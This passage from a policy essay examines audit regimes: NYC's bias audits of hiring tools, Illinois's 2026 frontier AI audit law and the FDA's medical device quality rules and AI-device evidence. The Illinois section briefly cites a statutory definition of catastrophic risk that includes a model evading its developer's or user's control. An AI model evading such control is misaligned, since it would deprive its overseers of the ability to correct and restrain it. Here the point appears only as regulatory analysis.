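Women have the higher selection rate in the last row because most of them applied for the warehouse jobs, where the tool selects a larger share of applicants. A combined audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0 for women and 0.84 for men, and neither figure would raise concern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not addressing the difference between aggregate ratios and ratios for each position. Pooling also lets an employer rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

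For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose that half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above it, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's, and the audit would not show this difference.

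Missing information about applicants makes the figures even less certain. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If the predictive tool had also assessed 200 people of unknown sex, all of them could have been women, and the tool could have selected none or all of them. Women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 20% (240 of 1,200) to 37% (440 of 1,200). Since the rate for men was 30%, the impact ratio for women could be as low as 0.67, or women could have the higher selection rate.

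Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This rule has a statistical reason, since a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable, but it often removes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results.

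When an employer lacks enough real data, an auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to produce ratios near 1.0 whatever the real tool does.

Vendors and auditors have nevertheless presented such audits as reassurance, although the law sets no pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result green on the basis of test data, and an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

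### Enforcement and its limits

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the December 2025 review, reports that DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Officials also hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

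DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations would help show how much weight an employer gives a score, which outsiders can't see from a website. In 2026 the agency gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and, in its client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

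Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it can't make the impact ratio more informative. If the city widened its definition of what the law covers, more employers would publish ratios based on pooled data and the median score. If it improved the metric but kept the definition, only the few employers that consider themselves covered would publish better figures. Employers still wouldn't have to show that their tools choose good employees, because the law doesn't mention validity. The lack of a validity requirement is an omission, whereas an audit based on random scores is closer to gaming, even if nobody intended to mislead.

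### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of the largest developers of frontier (most advanced) AI models. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Its sponsor in the state House, Daniel Didech, compared it with earlier government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel.

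The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company can't avoid this definition by changing how much weight it gives a score. From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk.

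A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

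The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its models and the risks of using them internally. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards must work.

Each year, the company must hire an outside auditor to check "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the company to have a framework and follow it, publish reports on new models and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. Any recommendations must concern how the company can better ensure compliance. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate or whether the remaining risk is low.

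The target of the audit is therefore compliance with the section, and much of that means compliance with a document the company wrote. Didech's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), was narrower, since the auditor would have reported only on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits in the final law as "examining model risks and mitigations", which is broader than the Act's wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits, which is closer to the text.

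An auditor may still have to look at some evidence about safety. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If a company publicly claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor checking the whole section could ask what tests support the claim. The Act also lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests the drafters expected auditors to examine the quality of risk assessments as well as confirm that they exist.

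In Illinois, the auditor can see unredacted documents. It cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. New York City employers only have to post a summary in the employment section of their own websites, and the city keeps no central public collection.

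### Conformity or safety

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a possible move from disclosure to independent verification. Without an audit, outsiders largely have to take a company's word that it follows its framework. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised before releasing a model, and whether a senior official had the authority to delay the release. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

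Conformity is also much easier to check than safety. The catastrophes the Act describes are too rare for an auditor to compare companies by how often they occur, and two competent experts may disagree about whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker. Detailed thresholds in a statute might be out of date within a year, but companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. An official finding that a model is "safe" could also mislead the public more than a finding that its developer followed the stated procedures.

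However, auditing companies against their own promises can penalise the ones that promise more. If a developer's framework requires six weeks of outside testing on whether its model helps with biological weapons, and the testing stops after five, the auditor might have to report a material deviation and the developer could face a penalty. Another developer, whose framework requires it only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", would comply even if it considered outside testing and did none.

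Publicity may limit this problem, because researchers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a company that makes a material change must publish its justification within 30 days. But market pressure is unlikely to keep the promises demanding. Customers choosing a model for programming or customer service have little reason to pay for protection against a biological attack, and most of the people an attack would harm are not customers.

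An auditor assessing the safety achieved would try to answer the question that matters most to those people. The auditor would test the model, try to get past its safeguards, and then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This would take more time, greater access and scarce expertise. It would also give the auditor much more discretion, which is worrying when the company can look for a lenient auditor. Leniency is easier to challenge in a conformity audit because the Attorney General can compare the findings with a written framework.

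Requiring the auditor to give an opinion on the framework's adequacy, with no pass mark or penalty attached, would avoid some of these difficulties and would at least expose the second developer's empty promise. Companies could arrange something similar under the current law, since their frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess whether safeguards work. A company that promised a thorough outside review would have to carry it out, and the auditor would check that it had, but the company decides how much to promise.

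The required assessment of internal controls could also turn into symbolic compliance if auditors only confirm that a safety office exists. The Act gives them grounds to do more, because it requires them to assess the "empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. By 1 January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish its first report on the law, including any changes it recommends. If developers have by then written vaguer frameworks to make their audits easier, the agency could recommend a minimum set of commitments for every framework.

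## How the US medical device regulator tried to look beyond compliance

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, so nobody knows yet how AI developers will respond to them. Medical device companies have a much longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated how they make their products since 1978 and sends inspectors to check. In 2011 companies told the agency that its enforcement often made them put compliance ahead of quality. The FDA has since tried to reward companies for doing more than comply. It has also dropped a definition of quality that closely resembled Juran's.

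### From fitness for use to ISO 13485

Until February 2026, FDA rules defined quality as the features that bear on a device's ability "to satisfy fitness-for-use, including safety and performance" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Companies also had to validate their designs with evidence that the specifications conformed with "user needs and intended use(s)". For example, the manufacturer of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, had to show that the pump met its specification and that a pump built to that specification would suit the nurses who set the dose.

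On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of these rules with a reference to ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. The text now in force, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), uses the definitions in ISO 13485 and ISO 9000, except where American law or the FDA's own definitions override them. ISO's definition of quality, which is based on fulfilling requirements, has therefore replaced fitness for use. The FDA adopted the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 and the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, so later changes by ISO won't apply unless the agency amends its rule.

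ISO 13485 began in 1996 as a supplement to ISO 9001 and still shares much of its content. But it is subtitled "Requirements for regulatory purposes" and leaves out two of ISO 9001's aims, customer satisfaction and continual improvement of the quality system. Companies monitor only whether they have met customers' requirements. They must keep the quality system suitable and effective, and make any changes needed for that or for the device's safety and performance.

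Both changes make sense in a standard that regulators enforce. An inspector enforcing customer satisfaction would have to prove what customers felt. Device laws require products to be safe and effective, which a company can achieve without improving every year. A manufacturer whose procedures have worked equally well for ten years can meet ISO 13485, but under ISO 9001 those procedures should have improved.

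ISO 13485 still covers customer requirements, however. If a hospital orders pumps with quieter alarms and the manufacturer accepts the order, the quieter alarm becomes a customer requirement that the manufacturer's quality system has to address. Under the draft of EN 18286, the same request would fall outside quality unless a regulation also required it.

### Whether the duties changed

FDA (2024) explained in the preamble to the new rule that the main aim was to stop companies from doing the same work twice. Many already followed ISO 13485 because other countries required it. The agency expected net savings of about $532 million a year and described the old and new requirements, taken as a whole, as "substantially similar". A comparison of the provisions closest to users' interests supports that description, with a few exceptions.

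| | Before 2 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Features bearing on fitness for use | Degree to which inherent characteristics fulfil requirements |
| Design validation | Evidence that specifications conform with user needs and intended uses | No separate definition, but the manufacturer must still validate the design for its intended use |
| Complaint | Alleged deficiency in identity, quality, durability, reliability, safety, effectiveness or performance | Similar list, with usability added and effectiveness removed |
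| Design review | Must include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review | Must include people from the functions concerned and other specialists |
| Reports of management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits | Company could withhold them from FDA inspectors | Open to inspectors |

The FDA had planned to write its own definition of "customer" but accepted ISO's after companies asked it to. It still limited how far it would protect customers' interests. ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to look after property that a customer has entrusted to it, but the FDA said it would enforce this only as far as the safety and effectiveness of the device depended on it. The FDA may act if a pump manufacturer damages a component supplied by a client and then builds it into a pump, but a client whose confidential drawings are lost will probably have to rely on its contract. The agency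 stated this limit only for customer property, but it did so because the law lets it write these rules to make devices safe and effective, and the same reason could limit other clauses about customers.

The phrase "safety and performance" caused more concern, because American law requires safety and effectiveness. A pump performs well if it delivers 5 millilitres an hour when a nurse sets it to 5, and it is effective if that helps the patient. The FDA agreed that the phrases were not interchangeable. In its final rule, it interprets "safety and performance" as "safety and effectiveness" in the part of ISO 13485's introduction where the difference mattered, and adds that ISO's wording does not relieve anyone of the duty to provide reasonable assurance of both safety and effectiveness. The statute's requirement is therefore closer to patient benefit than the standard's, although the FDA judges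 effectiveness mainly when it reviews a device before sale.

Users may have lost a safeguard in design review. Under the old rule, a pump's designers needed at least one reviewer who was not directly responsible for the stage under review. The FDA said the new wording gives companies flexibility and that it expects a similar approach to continue, but an inspector can no longer cite a company just for leaving that reviewer out. But in the preamble, the FDA still describes design review as a check on "the needs of the user", and it says that a user's mistake may count as a nonconformity that the company must investigate.

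The change in access to records is clearer. Inspectors can now read management reviews and audit reports, which companies had been able to withhold. Several companies wanted to keep withholding them because they feared the reports would become less complete and useful. The FDA replied that foreign regulators already read such reports, and that its own inspectors had always seen the complaints and defect data behind them. This reply addresses the worry about extra work better than the worry about candour. A quality manager who knows that an inspector will read the internal audit may well describe a problem more cautiously, which is the kind of corruption that Campbell predicted. But the inspector may also catch a problem that management had seen and ignored.

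These changes are modest for a rule that removed "fitness for use" from the definition of quality. The old definition may have had little influence on what inspectors did, and the industry's complaints in 2011 support that reading.

### The 2011 study

In October 2011 the FDA published *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, a study of devices already on sale. In *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality*, a critical account of the study, the lawyer Newberger (2011) writes that the FDA interviewed its own and outside experts, held blinded interviews with companies, and searched press reports, articles and conference material. It also analysed its databases of recalls and adverse events, which are deaths, injuries and malfunctions that a device may have caused.

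The main finding was that reports of serious adverse events had grown 8% a year faster than the industry since 2001. *FDA* (Akre, 2011), an article on a news site about injuries from surgical mesh, gives more figures. Industry revenue rose from $73.6 billion in 2001 to $147.6 billion in 2009, or about 9% a year, which implies that serious reports grew roughly 17% a year. There were about 28,000 serious reports in 2009. Recalls rose more slowly, from 540 in 2003 to 763 in 2009, or about 6% a year.

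Infection Control Today's *FDA Cites Gaps in Medical Device Quality* (2011) reported that more than half of the recalls resulted from failures in product design or in the control of manufacturing processes. Heart devices, laboratory tests and general hospital and surgical devices accounted for about 60% of adverse event reports. Radiology devices were recalled most often, according to Janic's *Recommended FDA report*, so the products with the most recalls were not those with the most adverse event reports.

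In the interviews, companies told the FDA that they often had to put compliance before quality, because a compliance failure was more likely to bring a critical inspection report or a warning letter. They also complained that inspectors interpreted the rules inconsistently.

Companies also said that improving a device could force them to update or recall the ones already in use. Suppose that nurses sometimes misread a pump's display and its manufacturer designs a clearer one. The FDA might treat the new display as evidence that the old one was unsafe, and require the company to update or recall every pump already in hospitals. The company could avoid this by leaving the display alone. Newberger pointed out that draft FDA guidance from the same year made the problem worse, because it said that changing a device in response to a known risk would probably require a new application and might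 require a recall.

The study also attributed manufacturers' neglect of quality to the market, which rewarded low prices and fast innovation because hospitals couldn't easily compare manufacturers' quality records.

### What the data can't show

The FDA questioned the quality of devices because reports had risen, but reports can rise while devices become safer.

| | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of a device | 100 million | 200 million |
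| Serious incidents | 10,000 | 17,500 |
| Incidents per million uses | 100 | 87.5 |
| Share of incidents reported | 30% | 60% |
| Reports received | 3,000 | 10,500 |

Reports grow by a factor of 3.5, about the same as 17% a year for eight years, while the risk per use falls by an eighth. The FDA study acknowledged both effects. It suggested that the agency adjust for the number of devices on the market, though the study itself did not, and it mentioned that the agency had been reminding companies of their duty to report.

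Reporting habits could matter greatly because manufacturers file most of the reports. Their reports rose from 65,217 in 2003 to 141,065 in 2007, when they made up 94% of the total, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). A company that has just received a warning letter may start reporting doubtful cases it used to leave out. The FDA had no definitive explanation when reports jumped by 21% in 2005, according to The Gray Sheet's *Device Adverse Event Reports Hit Record High; FDA Can’t Say Why*. Report counts could also understate harm, since Akre argues that many injured patients and their doctors never report at all.

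Newberger adds that people with heart devices are often old and ill, and that a manufacturer must report a death if the device "may have caused or contributed" to it. Many reports about heart devices may therefore reflect the patients' age and illness more than faults in the devices. Recall figures have a similar weakness, because tougher enforcement can lead companies to recall products they would once have left on sale.

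The databases therefore don't establish that quality was falling, and they can't show that a focus on compliance had harmed it. The evidence for that harm comes from interviews with companies, which had an interest in lighter enforcement. The claim is still plausible, because the economics of audited effort would predict it and the companies described specific decisions. But the study had no similar companies under lighter inspection to compare them with.

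The same caution applies to the claim in FDA's *Case for Quality* that manufacturers who manage the main risks to quality often receive fewer complaints and spend less on quality problems than their competitors. Managing risk may well produce those results, but a company with simple products or plenty of money may find it easier both to manage risks and to avoid complaints.

Inspection results gave the FDA another reason to try something new. *Update on FDA Medical Device Quality Initiatives* (Silverman, 2014), by the agency's head of device compliance, shows that inspections serious enough to call for official action fell from 225 in 2005 to 157 in 2008, then rose to 260 in 2013. Inspectors kept finding the same problems. Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, compared this to whack-a-mole, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The totals can't show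 whether companies were getting worse, since they also depend on how many sites the FDA visited and how it chose them. But they do suggest that punishing the same faults each year had not eliminated them.

### Appraisals without a pass mark

The FDA began its response, the Case for Quality, in 2011 and from 2014 developed it with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership that includes companies, patient groups and hospitals. They decided to assess maturity, meaning how well an organisation plans, carries out and improves its work. For this they chose the Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a set of practices that the US Department of Defense had used to manage its suppliers.

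MDIC's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* describes a trial that started in January 2018. At least two outside appraisers visited each factory for about a week. They mainly interviewed staff and watched them work, because FDA inspectors had already read the factory's procedures several times. They scored the factory on 11 practice areas, including planning, control of changes, and whether senior managers supported improvement. The factory received detailed results and the FDA received a summary. The company paid for the appraisal, discussed its progress with the appraisers during the year, and sent the FDA performance figures every quarter.

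Organisations that had already used CMMI warned that requiring a particular score in return for a benefit "created a new compliance model". The FDA therefore set no pass mark and promised not to use the scores for enforcement. It also withheld the appraisal questions from participants so they wouldn't rehearse. Many participants still prepared as if for an inspection, and appraisers could spend a day persuading staff to speak openly.

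Participants had similar trouble with the quarterly figures. They first sent compliance statistics, assuming the FDA wanted those. The organisers then asked each company for the measures it already used to manage safety, effectiveness, reliability and availability. These were four of the seven aspects of quality that an MDIC group had proposed as important to patients, hospitals and insurers. The organisers had practical reasons for keeping the list short, and the pilot left out patient satisfaction, usability and compatibility with other products. So although the programme was meant to look beyond compliance, it did not ask whether users liked the product or found it easy to use, which are the issues a nurse struggling with a pump would be most likely to raise.

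In return, the FDA offered fewer inspections and faster decisions. It could still inspect a participating site if it had a specific safety concern.

| | 2018 pilot | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | FDA skipped them | FDA may consider the appraisal when it schedules them |
| Inspections before approval of a new high-risk device | FDA generally skipped them if it had inspected the site before | FDA may still carry them out |
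| Target for reviewing a change in manufacturing, normally 30 days | 5 business days | 10 calendar days |
| Target for reviewing a move to another site, normally 180 days | 10 business days | 25 calendar days |

Skipping inspections for companies that have already shown they comply lowers *p*, the reward for audited effort in the earlier worked example. Faster reviews reduce the time some improvements take. Both changes should leave companies more time for work that inspectors don't check. The FDA could offer them without defining user benefit, because each company chose its own improvements.

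But the faster reviews did not solve the problem of the pump display. They covered manufacturing changes to devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most devices that need FDA review before sale go through a lighter procedure called 510(k). Akre reports that more than 30,000 did so in the years when only 303 new devices needed premarket approval. The pilot offered no faster reviews for 510(k) devices, and its appraisals did not cover design, although design failures were among the main causes of recalls in the 2011 study.

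### Results from willing companies

By June 2019, companies had enrolled 51 sites, and 46 were still active. The active sites belonged to 23 manufacturers, and only six of these sites belonged to small manufacturers. The other five sites had withdrawn, for reasons that included a takeover, other priorities and, in one case, the limited value of what the FDA offered. MDIC reports that 81.5% of participants completed a second appraisal after a year or committed to one.

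Staff who had taken part liked the appraisals. Of the 236 who answered a survey, 85% said the method had direct value for product quality, 98% saw no conflict with compliance, and none reported a negative experience. *CDRH’s Case for Quality and CMMI* (Lear and Kaplan, 2022) reported that in a larger survey in 2021, 89% of 305 respondents thought the appraisal had identified ways to improve product quality. It also described a company whose complaints fell from 485 to 24 per million. Lear and Kaplan both work for ISACA, the association that runs the appraisals, and presumably chose a case that made the appraisals look good.

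MDIC says that participants reduced defects, made more improvements and increased production. The results are promising but are weak evidence of what would happen at a typical company. Only sites with a good inspection record could join, and their managers had to be willing to pay for the appraisal and let outsiders question their staff. Managers like that might have improved their factories without the programme. Survey answers about the value of an appraisal are also only an indirect measure of whether devices got better.

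The pilot's most useful finding may be MDIC's conclusion that companies had designed their systems for corrective and preventive action more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. These systems are supposed to find the cause of a defect and stop it from recurring. The conclusion is MDIC's interpretation of low scores in the areas that drive improvement. But it is stronger evidence than the complaints companies made in 2011, because it came from watching people work at sites with good inspection records. The FDA requires these systems because it wants companies to learn from defects, but a company can meet the requirement by opening a file for each defect, filling in every field and closing it on time, without finding the cause.

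### The programme since 2021

In 2021 the pilot became a permanent scheme, now called the Voluntary Improvement Program. The FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) sets out the agency's role in the program and describes compliance as a baseline. Appraisers don't assess compliance, and participants receive no rating or certificate.

The guidance weakened the main incentive to participate. In a May 2022 presentation, ISACA was still telling companies that participating sites would skip routine inspections. Sixteen months later, the FDA said only that it might take an appraisal into account. According to the guidance, federal law requires the FDA to schedule inspections by risk and lists factors it must consider, including a site's compliance history and recalls. The list also allows for other criteria, so the FDA can consider an appraisal.

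Few companies have joined the programme. According to a report from the FDA's device centre, just over 100 facilities were enrolled, in an industry of nearly 22,000 manufacturing firms. By 2025 the FDA was overseeing 25,530 registered firms, so the programme reaches well under 1% of them unless enrolment has grown sharply.

The programme's status in 2026 is uncertain. The official page, FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023), was still online in August 2026, but its latest dated news was from September 2023, and a reference to draft guidance "issued on [date]" still had the placeholder in it. The FDA does not seem to have announced plans to expand or end the programme. Meanwhile, inspections have continued under the new rule. In June 2026 an FDA official said that weaknesses in risk management were still the most common reason for citing companies over their quality systems, according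 to RAPS's *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*.

MDIC has also tried the approach on companies with known compliance problems, which the original pilot had excluded. These companies reported that their relationship with the FDA had improved and that some enforcement actions had ended, according to Citeline's *MDIC’s ASC Pilot Shows Continuous Improvement Approach May Work For More Manufacturers*. If more companies see the same results, appraisals may be useful to firms that struggle with the rules as well as to those that already follow them. However, a company already facing enforcement has a strong reason to cooperate, so the results do not show that appraisals would work without that threat.

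### The part a regulator can enforce

Steve Silverman, the compliance director who asked in 2014 whether the FDA was using the right methods, later defended the older approach. In *The Case For Quality*, he still supports the programme he helped to launch but argues that the industry should promote compliance as a good goal in itself.

Enforcing legal compliance has considerable advantages. Under the FDA's rule, a device is legally "adulterated" if its manufacturer breaks any applicable quality system requirement. The agency can therefore act against a careless pump manufacturer before anyone is hurt, without proving that a particular pump is defective. It can't do so merely because a manufacturer scores badly in a maturity appraisal. Much of the required paperwork also protects patients. For example, implant makers have to keep distribution records, which are needed to find people with a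 faulty pacemaker.

The Case for Quality itself depended on enforcement. The FDA could skip routine inspections at the first participating sites because earlier inspections had shown which ones complied. A regulator that relied only on voluntary appraisals would have no way to identify compliant sites and no power over companies that stayed away.

The same legal power helps explain why companies concentrate on compliance. A missing signature and a confusing display can both matter to an inspector, but it is much easier to prove that a signature is missing. The FDA could reduce companies' focus on compliance by concentrating its inspections on faults that affect patients, as it planned to do in a 2014 trial at up to five makers of battery-powered implants.

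Critics of the new rule can object that ISO 13485 has no concept of quality beyond compliance. Once a pump manufacturer has met every requirement, it has no reason under the standard to make the pump easier to use, and the standard lacks the clauses on satisfaction and continual improvement that would encourage the company to do more. The FDA's preamble similarly describes a culture of quality as one that "meets regulatory requirements" through behaviour, attitudes and processes.

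The objection is partly wrong about the text of ISO 13485, which covers customers' requirements as well as legal ones, requires designers to consider usability, and uses a vocabulary in which quality is a matter of degree. It is more convincing about enforcement, because an inspector can cite a company for falling short of a requirement but can't reward it for exceeding one. This was also true before 2026, when the FDA's rules still defined quality as fitness for use, and companies said even then that they were putting compliance first. A broader definition in EN 18286 might therefore change little unless assessors also had something broader to check.

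Buyers could provide the missing reward if they knew which manufacturers were better. MDIC lists the lack of comparative data as one of the three barriers that the 2011 study identified. The programme has not removed this barrier, because it issues no rating that a hospital could use to choose between two pumps. Publishing the scores would help the hospital, but it would also give every manufacturer a reason to rehearse for the appraisal, which the FDA had tried to prevent by withholding the questions.

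## Clearance and proof of benefit for medical software

For most medical devices it reviews, the FDA checks whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a narrower test than whether it helps patients. Since 2020, German law has required manufacturers that want public health insurers to pay for an app that helps treat or monitor an illness to show that the app has a positive effect on care.

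An app must pass the American test to be sold, and the German test to be covered by public insurance. A company can sell an app privately in Germany once the app meets EU device law. But most Germans have public insurance and are used to it paying for treatment, so an app that fails the German test loses most of its market.

### Substantial equivalence

Under the American 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer picks a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Showing this doesn't always require a study on patients.

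Suppose a company has software that marks suspected bleeding in brain scans. The predicate finds 90% of bleeds in a set of stored scans, and the new software finds 91%. The FDA can clear the new software without knowing whether hospitals that use the predicate treat strokes any sooner. If nobody established this for the predicate, the company doesn't have to establish it for the new software, which can then serve as the predicate for another device.

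*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traced these chains back one step for the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The 159 that came through 510(k) relied on 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had also come through 510(k). The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Fifty of the predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices, so an AI product can be cleared on the basis of its similarity to conventional software.

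A new type of device with no suitable predicate can go through the De Novo procedure, in which the FDA judges it on its own evidence. The median De Novo review in 2024 took 372 days, compared with 151 for 510(k), so manufacturers have a good reason to look for a predicate.

Small differences between devices can add up along a chain of clearances, a process critics call predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reports that loose readings of "intended use" have let the FDA clear heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. It also cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled.

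Creep can happen even when everyone reads the rules strictly. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a median sample size of 300 among devices that reported one. If all 300 scans in a test contained a bleed, chance would typically move a measured sensitivity of 90% up or down by about 1.7 percentage points. A true drop of 2 points would therefore often go unnoticed. After five such drops, the software would find only 80% of bleeds, although each version had looked equivalent to the one before.

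Equivalence is still a reasonable test in many cases. If the predicate helps patients and the new version differs only in having a clearer display, another trial would be expensive and add little evidence. A device can also have good evidence that the clearance procedure didn't require. *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization* (Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues, 2026) describes Somryst, an insomnia app that the FDA cleared in 2020 as equivalent to the same company's app for substance use disorder. Somryst had already gone through a randomised trial with 303 people, even though its clearance looks like an extreme case of creep. A doctor could not have learned about the trial from the clearance, which would have been the same without it.

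### The evidence behind AI-enabled devices

Three research groups have examined how much clinical evidence supports the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list. Lin and colleagues read the agency's decision summaries. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) also uses those summaries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a search for registered trials linked to each device.

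| | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices authorised up to | July 2023 | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| Number of devices | 691 | 903 | 1,357 |
| With any study of the kind counted | 368 (53%) reported a study design | 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study | 34 (2.5%) had a registered trial |
| With prospective data | 53 (7.7%) | 53 (5.9%) | 30 (2.2%) |
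| With a randomised trial | 6 | 12 | Not counted |
| With patient outcomes | 3 | Not counted | 3 |

The 56% in the middle column is less reassuring than it sounds, because a clinical performance study can consist of running the software on old scans. At least 193 of the 505 studies did this, and another 259 summaries didn't give the design. A prospective study, which follows patients from the start, is better at showing what happens when a doctor has to act on the output.

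The 2.5% in the last column is probably too low. Windecker and colleagues examined a shorter list of devices and found 53 with prospective studies, so a search limited to linked and registered trials must have missed some. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted and that manufacturers may hold unpublished studies, though patients and hospitals can't use those.

Of the 34 registered trials, 28 used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome. Three measured processes, such as the speed of work, and three measured something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

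The other 1,354 devices may still be useful, and they may not all need a trial of survival. Radiology accounts for 78% of the list, and a program that measures the size of an organ may affect a patient's health only through several later decisions. It might be enough to show that radiologists make fewer mistakes or finish sooner with such a program. An accuracy study on stored scans doesn't show that either, because any improvement depends on what staff would have done without the program. The same was true of the triage tool, which flagged patients the nurses had already spotted.

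The lack of evidence is harder to excuse when the software is itself the treatment. Amyx and colleagues looked at 45 digital therapeutics, which deliver treatment through software, often together with hardware. Only 21 had a main randomised trial for their original use, and the results of only nine of those trials had been published by the time the FDA first authorised the product. For 24 products, no study results of any kind were available by then. Treatments can also do harm without malfunctioning. Amyx and colleagues mention an online training programme that increased self-harm among people with suicidal thoughts.

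Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives more than carelessness. Investors reward clearance, insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes, and the company may have replaced the version being tested by the time a trial ends. They propose a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. Trials of that size could be worthwhile for a tool used to decide who gets treated for a stroke, but would be hard to justify for one that measures organs.

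### Recalls and missing validation

If clinical studies catch faults, devices tested in them should be recalled less often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for specialty, year of clearance and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

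*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw figures for the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose summaries didn't mention clinical studies.

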